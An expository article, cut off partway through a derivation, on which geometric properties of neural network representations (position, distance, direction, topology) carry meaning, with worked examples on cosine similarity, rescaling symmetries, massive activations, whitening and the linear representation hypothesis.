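# Which Geometric Properties of Neural Network Representations Carry Meaning: Position, Distance, Direction and Topology

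## Representation spaces and the four properties

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into lists of numbers, with new lists at each layer. A list of 2,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on graph paper. A large set of inputs therefore gives a cloud of points. Some points lie close together, some differences between points run parallel, and some groups of points form strips or rings. Neural geometry is the study of how this arrangement organises information. *Capsule Lens* (2026), a paper on tracking such arrangements, describes the field as a set of "overarching hypotheses supported by suggestive yet partial evidence".

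The hypotheses differ over which property of the cloud corresponds to what the inputs mean. It might be position (where a point lies), distance (how far it is from other points), direction (which way to move to turn one concept into another) or topology (how the points connect into a larger shape).

### How a layer produces a point

A network is a chain of functions, its layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, define the representation of an input x at layer l as the result after l steps:

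h(x) = f_l( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

If the layer has D neurons, h(x) is a list of D numbers, called the activation vector of the input at that layer. The layer's representation space is the space of its possible activation vectors. Each layer has its own space, and the number of dimensions can change from one layer to the next.

*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper, gives the dimensions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The last convolutional block produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each location. The network averages over the 49 locations to get one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole picture. A linear layer then computes 1,000 class scores, each a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers plus a constant, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities. A picture of a cat and a picture of a lorry are thus two points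 in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the classifier's output for each depends only on where its point lies.

A language model has one vector per token (a word or a fragment of a word) at each layer, so a sentence of ten tokens gives ten points in each layer's representation space. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download, both with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 36.

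Both models are transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, a starting vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far:

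h_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l

Here h_0 is the embedding and u_k is the update from layer k. Each update has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector on its own. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and attention allows its vectors in the two sentences to become different. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token that might come next. The individual axes of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that acts on it to match would leave the output unchanged.

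### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small function, separate from the network, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from its activation vector h. It computes Wh + b, where W and b are learned from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, W reduces to a single vector w, and the probe predicts yes on one side of the flat boundary w·h + b = 0 and no on the other. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the word "probe" for such classifiers to Alain and Bengio (2017).

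Steering means changing the activation vector h while the network runs to change the output. The simplest version replaces h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation vector over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

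Both methods need a concept that somebody has picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second model that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

For any one input, almost all of the coefficients z are zero. The list of directions is usually several times as long as the vector. For the gpt-oss models, a list eight times as long would hold 23,040 directions. Researchers then look for what the inputs that activate a given direction have in common. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot-control networks, points out that this method assumes each concept is a single direction before anyone has looked at its shape.

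### Four properties of four points

Two dimensions are enough to define the properties. Suppose that a layer had only two neurons, and that it gave four words these (invented) activation vectors:

- cat (1, 1)
- kitten (1, 2)
- dog (3, 1)
- puppy (3, 2)

The points are the corners of a rectangle two units wide and one unit high.

A point's position is its location relative to the origin (0, 0). A claim about position ties a concept to a region. In this example, the adults lie below height 1.5 and the young animals above it. Such a claim holds only for one layer of one network. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers that encode the same Persian cat, one at [0.82, −0.34, 0.91, …] in 512 dimensions and the other at [−0.47, 0.65, −0.23, …] in 2,048. The two lists have nothing visible in common because the coordinates depend on each network's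 design and random starting values.

Distance is how far apart two points are. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates, which gives 1 from cat to kitten, 2 from cat to dog and √5, about 2.24, from cat to puppy. A metric is any consistent rule that assigns a distance to every pair of points, so distance can also be measured along a curved surface on which the points lie. The usual claim about distance is that nearer points are more alike in meaning.

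Direction concerns displacements, the arrows from one point to another. Subtracting cat from kitten gives (0, 1), and so does subtracting dog from puppy. To claim that direction carries meaning is to claim that the same displacement changes the same concept from any starting point, for example that adding (0, 1) to the point for any adult animal gives the point for its young. The angle between two displacements measures how closely their directions match.

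Cosine similarity also measures an angle, but usually the one at the origin between two activation vectors. For vectors a and b, the similarity is a·b divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors for cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

The topology of a shape consists of the properties that stay the same when one stretches or bends it without tearing or gluing. Bailey (2026), in *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems*, stresses that a bare set of points has no topology worth measuring until an analyst turns it into a connected object, and that the result depends on how the analyst connects the points. Suppose one joins every pair of points no more than a distance r apart. At r = 1 the four words form two pieces, the cats and the dogs. At r = 2 they form a single ring. At r = 2.24 the diagonals also join, and filling in every triangle whose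 corners are all joined closes the hole. The Betti numbers count connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids, so at r = 2 they are 1, 1 and 0. In persistent homology, one tracks these counts as r grows and treats features that last over a long range of r as more credible.

### What a shift, a rotation, a stretch and a bend preserve

The four properties differ in how much mistreatment they survive, and the rectangle is small enough to check by hand.

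A shift adds the same vector to every point. Moving everything down by one unit sends cat to (1, 0), kitten to (1, 1), dog to (3, 0) and puppy to (3, 1). This changes every position but leaves every distance and displacement the same. Cosine similarity also changes, because it depends partly on position. Cat and dog now lie on the same ray from the origin, so their similarity rises from 0.89 to exactly 1, although neither has moved relative to the other.

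Rotating the original rectangle a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin moves cat to (−1, 1), kitten to (−2, 1), dog to (−1, 3) and puppy to (−2, 3). Distances and angles stay the same, including the angles at the origin. The step from adult to young changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), but it is still the same for both animals. Klabunde and colleagues place rotations in a larger family, the orthogonal transformations, which also includes reflections and reorderings of the neurons. All of these preserve distances and angles. Enlarging the whole picture evenly multiplies all distances by the same factor and doesn't change the angles.

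An uneven stretch can also change nearest neighbours and angles. Tripling the heights of the original points moves cat to (1, 3), kitten to (1, 6), dog to (3, 3) and puppy to (3, 6). Cat is now 3 units from kitten and 2 from dog, so its nearest neighbour is dog instead of kitten. The angle at cat between dog and puppy grows from 27 to 56 degrees. However, the step from adult to young is still the same for both animals, now (0, 3), and a horizontal line at height 4.5 still separates the two age groups.

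A point on the line through a and b has the form a + t(b − a). A linear map M sends it to Ma + tM(b − a), which lies on the line through Ma and Mb. If M is invertible, straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. A convex region, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, stays convex. M also preserves linear separability. If w·h + c separates two groups of representations h, the vector (M⁻¹)ᵀw with the same c separates them after M is applied. Adding a shift to M preserves all of these properties. A linear probe retrained after the map would do exactly as well as before, even if M changes the distances between points considerably.

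The smooth bend turns the original rectangle into an arch, as if it were a rubber bar, with its long top edge on the outside. It sends the point (x, y) to (−y cos φ, y sin φ), where φ is 90 degrees times (x − 1). Cat lands at (−1, 0), kitten at (−2, 0), dog at (1, 0) and puppy at (2, 0). The step from adult to young now points left for cats and right for dogs. All four points lie on one line with the adults between the young, so no straight line can separate adults from young. The filled rectangle has become half a ring, which is no longer convex because the segment from cat to dog crosses the gap under the arch. Kitten and puppy, which were 2 units apart, are now 4 apart.

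Bending the bar does not change how its parts are connected. The bar is still in one piece without a hole, and its outline is still a single closed loop. The bend is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse (straightening the bar) is also continuous. A network layer that acts as a homeomorphism can likewise change positions, distances and directions while preserving topology.

| Transformation | Positions | Distances | Cosine similarity | Angles between displacements | Straight lines, parallelism, convexity, linear separability | Connected pieces and holes |
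|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotation about the origin | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uneven stretch | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Smooth bend | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

A "no" means that the transformation does not preserve the property in general. It may still preserve the property for particular pairs. For example, cat and dog are 2 units apart both before and after the bend.

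Topology, in the last column, is robust because it ignores so much. It does not distinguish the arch from the straight bar or identify which corner is the kitten. The robustness also applies only to the underlying shape, which researchers have to estimate from the distances between a finite sample of points. Applying the joining rule to the four bent points produces no ring at any r. Recovering the loop would require many more points along the outline.

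### Three senses of "carries meaning"

Researchers who say that a geometric property carries meaning may be making any of three separate claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the property makes information readable. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* defines readability relative to a class of readout functions and a tolerance ε. A concept is readable from the activation vectors if the best function in the class recovers its value with an average error of at most ε. The result depends on the class. A linear probe may fail because only a curved boundary can pick out the information, and a very flexible probe may succeed because it computes the concept itself. Barez and colleagues describe a standard check, due to Hewitt and Liang, which trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy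 on the real ones. Even a probe that passes this check shows little about shape, since a concept can remain readable while the distances between its values change, as with the stretched rectangle, and its topology can change too.

The second claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that changing it inside the network changes the output as predicted. A tiny network in the appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a property can be readable without being used. The network takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k and k. The output is the sum of these units weighted by 0, 1 and 0, so only the second affects the output.

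Given the inputs i = 3, j = 4 and k = 5, the hidden units hold 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. Changing the second unit from 12 to 20 changes the output to 20, but changing the first from 7 to 100 has no effect, because that unit has a weight of zero. So although probes recover i + j from the first unit and k from the third without error for every input, the network does not compute its output by adding i and j and then adding k to their sum.

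In a large network, nobody can find the answer by inspecting the weights like this, so researchers intervene, for example by steering or amnesic probing. Amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, removes the information a probe can decode and measures how the network's behaviour changes. For a probe with direction w, the edit replaces h with h − (h·w / w·w) w, which deletes the part of h along w.

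Neither intervention is a perfect test. Behaviour may stay the same because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change because the edit disturbed other concepts. Interventions can also test a whole shape. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues push activation vectors along paths that follow different geometries and compare the behaviour each path produces.

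The third claim is that the geometry matches relations that people recognise. In *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives two examples. Days of the week form a circle, and colours form a surface ordered by hue, saturation and lightness. In the invented rectangle, the two parallel sides match the relation between an adult animal and its young.

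A property can match in this way without the network using it. The first unit of the adding network places the sums i + j in the correct order along a line, at exactly the right distances, but the output does not depend on it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they allow for concepts in a network that people have no words for. A property could therefore also be readable and used without matching any relation that a person would recognise.

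## Straight-line distance and cosine similarity

A simple argument supports the idea that nearby points have similar meanings. Suppose the next step of a network computes a score w·h from the activation vector h. The scores for two vectors a and b differ by w·(a − b), which is at most the length of w times the distance from a to b in size. So inputs with almost the same activation vector must get almost the same score. But points that are far apart can also get the same score, if the displacement between them is at right angles to w.

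Word embeddings gave the idea empirical support. WordSim-353 is a list of word pairs that people rated for similarity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between these ratings and the cosine similarities from word2vec, a set of word embeddings from 2013. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the cosine similarities put the pairs in the same order.

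Tests like this usually rely on cosine similarity because the length of a vector seems to hold something other than meaning. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) treats the length of a word's embedding as the word's importance and the direction as its meaning. The choice of measure can change which word is closest. Among the four animals in the invented rectangle, puppy (3, 2) is the farthest from cat (1, 1) in a straight line but the closest by cosine similarity, at 0.98, against 0.95 for kitten and 0.89 for dog.

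For vectors of length one the disagreement disappears. Writing ‖a‖ for the length of a,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

A higher cosine then always means a shorter distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

Cosine similarity is also a sum with one term per coordinate, and sometimes the individual terms can be interpreted. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied a linear transformation that makes the axes of 300-dimensional word embeddings as statistically independent as possible. The cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485, of which 0.296 came from a single axis whose top words concern spectra.

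### Rescaling that leaves the output unchanged

The main objection to all this needs only one line of algebra. Suppose that the next step is linear, so that it computes Wh. Take any invertible matrix D, replace h by Dh, and replace W by WD⁻¹:

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

The output is the same for every input. The distances and angles between activation vectors generally are not.

An output with weights (2, 3) is 2 for the vector (1, 0) and 5 for the vector (1, 1). The matrix D = diag(1, 10) multiplies the second coordinate by ten, so the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10). If the weights change to (2, 0.3) to compensate, the outputs are still 2 and 5. But the cosine similarity between the vectors falls from 1/√2, or 0.71, to 1/√101, or 0.10, and the distance between them grows from 1 to 10. Someone using these measures would call the two inputs fairly similar in the first network and nearly unrelated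 in the second, and the networks' behaviour can't show which description is right.

More generally, the dot product a·b becomes aᵀDᵀDb, so choosing D amounts to choosing a metric. All cosines stay the same only if DᵀD is a multiple of the identity matrix, that is, if D is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) calls the freedom to choose D a gauge freedom, a term from physics.

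### How regularisation chooses the scale

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied the problem in recommender systems, where the equations have exact solutions. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Matrix factorisation approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item and k columns. Each row of B is an item's embedding, and each row of XA is a user's. A user's predicted interest in an item is the dot product of the two embeddings.

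Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on large values, known as regularisation. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives, in which ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

error + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

error + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Scaling the columns of A by a diagonal matrix D and those of B by D⁻¹ leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged. The first objective depends on A and B only through that product, so every choice of D gives an equally good solution with the same recommendations. The cosine similarities, however, depend on D. When k equals the number of items, one choice of D makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. Another makes the similarities between users identical to those between the raw rows of X.

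The second objective fixes the scale. Let p and q be the sums of squares of one column on the user side and on the item side. Multiplying the user column by d and dividing the item column by d changes their penalty from p + q to d²p + q/d², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Training therefore chooses the scale that makes them equal, and the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not change cosines.

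This makes the cosines reproducible, but it is a poor reason to trust them. The balance comes from a term meant to prevent overfitting, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best similarities in practice. The second objective is not an obvious choice on other grounds either, because the first tends to predict unseen data better. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three permitted rescalings of the same trained model gave very different cosine similarities between items.

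### Neighbours in two small classifiers

Cain measured how much a change of D can alter cosine similarity in two trained networks, a two-layer network for images of handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and a small convolutional network for the photographs in CIFAR-10. In each, Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and put its inverse into the final classifier. The original and modified networks made the same prediction on every test image, but the cosine similarity between pairs of images changed by an average of 0.133 for Digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

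Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after, and compared the two lists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged about 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten that share s members have an overlap of s/(20 − s), so 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed the same. Cain overstates the effect by taking 0.72 to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed.

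Stronger distortions changed more of the neighbours. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the overlap on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.63 (between seven and eight neighbours kept), and 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour.

The algebra guarantees identical predictions, so the new information is the size of the changes, which depends on the matrices Cain picked. The experiments give no evidence that ordinary training produces two networks that differ by a stretch of 20. Cain also inserted D as an extra step, and whether a network could have the distorted vectors without it depends on what else the layer does.

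### Which changes of coordinates remain

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result about matrix factorisation but attributes it to the training objective. Many embedding models, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, scale each vector to length one before computing the loss. The loss then depends on the cosines, so changing them would generally increase the loss. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the cosines unchanged. For example, the cosine between (1, 10) and (1, 0) is still 0.10 after (1, 10) is scaled to length one.

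Bouhsine's conclusion that requiring item vectors to have length one rules out every rescaling is slightly too strong. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 0.75 keeps both lengths at about one but raises the cosine to 0.44. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling because its length would become 1.2, and such exceptions are unlikely with thousands of items in varied directions.

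The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues also recommend training on cosine similarity, and Bouhsine concedes that their warning holds for models trained on plain dot products. However, Bouhsine's reply applies mostly to finished embeddings. It applies less to a language model's hidden vectors, because the usual loss depends on the scores of possible next tokens and does not directly constrain the cosines between those vectors.

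For hidden layers, a better reply is that the next step is rarely just linear. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes various activation functions allow. Applying a matrix A before the activation function σ is harmless if applying some matrix B after σ has the same effect, so that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, because the next layer can then cancel B.

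ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Multiplying a neuron's value by ten before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it by ten afterwards. The same is not true of rotation. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). Rotating them a quarter turn anticlockwise first gives (1, 1) and (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No matrix applied after ReLU can have the same effect as this rotation, because it would have to send (1, 0) to both (1, 1) and (2, 1).

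A ReLU hidden layer can therefore be changed in two ways without altering the network's output: by reordering the neurons and by multiplying each neuron by its own positive factor. Reordering leaves cosine similarities unchanged, but rescaling can alter them, so the worked example above still applies. To apply diag(1, 10), one multiplies the second neuron's incoming weights and its constant by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, with no extra step added to the network. A penalty on squared weights would favour some scales over others, but, as in matrix factorisation, for a reason unrelated to meaning. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, only reordering is possible.

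Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result in a small image classifier. They changed the coordinates before one activation, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Randomly reordering the coordinates and multiplying them by positive factors reduced accuracy far less than randomly rotating them.

In a transformer's residual stream, the normalisation step can prevent the next layer from undoing a stretch of the coordinates. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Leaving the gains aside, RMSNorm sends (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1). If the vectors are first multiplied by diag(1, 10), which stretches the second coordinate tenfold, the results are (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0.14, 1.41). A matrix that restored the original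 results would have to leave the first two unchanged, so it would have to be the identity, which cannot turn (0.14, 1.41) back into (1, 1).

Rotating a vector before root-mean-square normalisation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that once the gains are folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, the only remaining freedom is an orthogonal transformation and a positive scale, both shared by all layers, and neither affects cosines. If the gains stay in place, Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, provided the gains distinguish the coordinates. In tests on several models, including Llama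 3.1 and Qwen2.5, these changes altered the output scores by little more than 0.0001.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and other older models use, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before rescaling. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on the output, but it can change cosines, as shifting the invented rectangle did. Subtracting each vector's own average before comparing vectors prevents this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that, after this subtraction, LayerNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm with gains and offsets.

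| Where the vector lies | Changes that can leave the output the same | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before a purely linear step | any invertible matrix | can change |
| ReLU hidden layer | reordering; a positive factor for each neuron | can change |
| Sigmoid hidden layer | reordering | stays the same |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations and reflections; one shared scale | stays the same |
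| Residual stream with LayerNorm | as with RMSNorm, within the centred vectors; a number added to all coordinates | stays the same after centring |

These results concern changes of coordinates that fit the network's design. They do not rule out that two quite different sets of weights compute the same function. They also apply only to the stream itself, not to the normalised vector after the gains have acted. The gains and the next matrix are two linear steps in a row, so the original objection applies again to cosines measured between them.

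### A few large coordinates

Cosine similarity may be a bad measure of meaning even when no permitted change of coordinates can alter it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1, but adding a third coordinate of 100 to both raises it to 0.9998.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens into the contributions of each of 768 dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. One to five dimensions dominated the similarity in the later layers. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. That dimension's average value in the final layer was 180, while the other dimensions averaged close to zero.

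The same dimensions also determined which pairs had high cosine similarity. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the recalculated similarities explained only 5% of the variation in the original ones. Yet in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant dimensions to zero barely changed the models' predictions. The values of these dimensions depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

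Later work found that these dimensions can matter for prediction. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of eight newer models for dimensions with extreme values on most inputs. They found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. Setting them to zero cut next-token prediction accuracy from 43% to 34% in Pythia-12B and from 50% to 32% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but had almost no effect in two others. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the large dimensions raised the scores of frequent tokens such as "the". These dimensions can therefore help predict common words, but two contexts that both call for a common word need not have similar meanings.

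*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports persistently large dimensions in Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, and proposes that their function is instead to rescale the other dimensions. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same root mean square, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. The gain on the huge coordinate is often tiny (0.006 in one case, against an average near 1), so almost none of it reaches the next layer directly. If this is right, a cosine taken in the residual stream gives full weight to a coordinate that the model uses mainly to rescale the others.

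Two experiments support the account. In a two-billion-parameter model, capping activations at 100 or less made training diverge. When Qiu and colleagues gave a version of the model a separate learned way to rescale its vectors, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly.

A set of vectors is anisotropic when it is spread unevenly over directions, as happens when a few coordinates dominate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured anisotropy in the token embeddings of six large models and found it about 60 times higher in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model.

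In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 measures of similarity on 19 text encoders to test when uneven variance makes cosine similarity less accurate. On the ten encoders whose variance was well spread, the best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation with the correct labels. On the other nine, the margin was 0.055, and the best measures were ones that limit the influence of any single large coordinate, for instance by comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values. GPT-2 was the worst case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate.

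Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance. On the nine crowded encoders, the average correlation for cosine rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the directions of greatest variance made cosine slightly worse, presumably because those directions contain information about meaning.

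### Whitening

Timkey and van Schijndel used a simpler fix. They subtracted each coordinate's average and divided by its standard deviation, which brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer they tested. But like rank-order measures, this method depends on the choice of axes, which is a theoretical weakness because the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes.

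Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, argues that a measurement should not count as a property of a model's function if a rotation that preserves the model's outputs can change it. A standard procedure for counting the important components in a set of activation vectors fails this requirement. In one test, such rotations changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts.

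The coordinate-by-coordinate fixes work in practice because the large values sit on single axes, even though the architecture favours no axis. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues traced this alignment to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports their explanation.

Whitening avoids the dependence on axes. Let μ be the average of a large sample of vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Each vector x becomes

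z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

The new cloud has the same variance in every direction. The dot product of two whitened vectors is (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ). If somebody had first multiplied all the vectors by an invertible matrix D, the covariance would have been DΣDᵀ, and the dot product would have been

(a − μ)ᵀ Dᵀ (DΣDᵀ)⁻¹ D (b − μ) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

The D cancels. So whitening deals with the arbitrary scale and with the dominant dimensions at once.

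Ono and colleagues tested it on seven embedding models, estimating μ and Σ from up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text for each. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity of random pairs fell from 0.997 to 0.001, and the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 rose from 0.26 to 0.62. BERT and RoBERTa also improved. For word2vec, which already had little anisotropy, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Two models trained by contrasting pairs of sentences showed no significant change on word pairs and got worse on sentence pairs.

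Whitening the vectors can reverse a conclusion. One standard test of bias in embeddings measures whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are. Weapons were closer in the raw GPT-2 vectors, but instruments were closer after whitening. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 combinations of model and test.

Whitening is still a convention. It gives every direction equal variance, including directions that contain mostly noise, and the result depends on the sample used to estimate Σ. The next section, on directions, covers the related causal inner product. Distances along a curved surface need a different method.

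Other evidence suggests that some of the unevenness is worth keeping. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares directions for 28 semantic features with people's ratings of 301 words. The cosine similarities between the feature directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same features in the ratings. Features that go together in people's judgements therefore tend to have similar directions in the unwhitened space, and whitening changes the angles between these directions along with the unwanted angles.

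## Direction: concepts as lines of movement

Subtracting the word embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "king" from "queen". Researchers reported such regularities in 2013, in the embeddings of recurrent neural networks, an older design for language models. If gender corresponds to a single displacement, adding it to a masculine word should give the feminine one:

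queen ≈ king + (woman − man)

Analogy tests measure how often vector arithmetic on word embeddings gives the right answer. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the predicted answer is the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the vector king − man + woman. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the GloVe embeddings of 2014 reached 75% accuracy on such questions, but less than 30% on a larger set called BATS.

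The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to the activation vectors of whole networks. In the wording that became popular after 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version, that this holds for every feature a network uses, has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent as a circle. The weak version, that it holds for some features, is very hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model does not rule out directions for other concepts or in other models. The harder question is what conditions a direction must meet to count as representing a concept.

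### Concept vectors in the softmax model

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a precise answer for the last step of a language model. For a text x, let λ(x) be the final vector at the last token. For a token y, let γ(y) be its unembedding vector, the row of the final matrix that produces the score for y. The probability that y comes next is

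P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This formula is the softmax. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to "queen" and "king" depends only on the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors.

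Park and colleagues treat a concept as a factor that can vary while everything else stays fixed. Counterfactual pairs, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen), differ only in that factor. The concept has a linear representation if the differences γ(woman) − γ(man), γ(queen) − γ(king) and so on all point the same way, although their lengths may vary. The equation above implies that this direction works as a linear probe for every pair.

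Steering a model by adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds between any two words by v·(the difference between their unembedding vectors). A good gender vector should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French words more likely. Gender and language are causally separable, which means that every combination of their values is possible, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and one from English to Russian are not separable. The steering vector for a concept should therefore have a positive dot product with that concept's direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every causally separable concept.

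These requirements can pull apart, as four words with invented unembedding vectors show:

- king (0, 0)
- queen (1, 0)
- roi (1, 2)
- reine (2, 2)

The step from masculine to feminine is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 2) for both sexes. Adding the gender step (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, because (1, 0)·(1, 2) = 1. Adding (4, −2) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The direction that changes only gender, (4, −2), is therefore 27 degrees from the direction used to measure gender, (1, 0).

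A causal inner product removes this discrepancy. An inner product is a generalised dot product, uᵀMv for some suitable matrix M, and it is causal if it makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. Finding M by listing every concept would be hopeless, so Park and colleagues assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about one concept through its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

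⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

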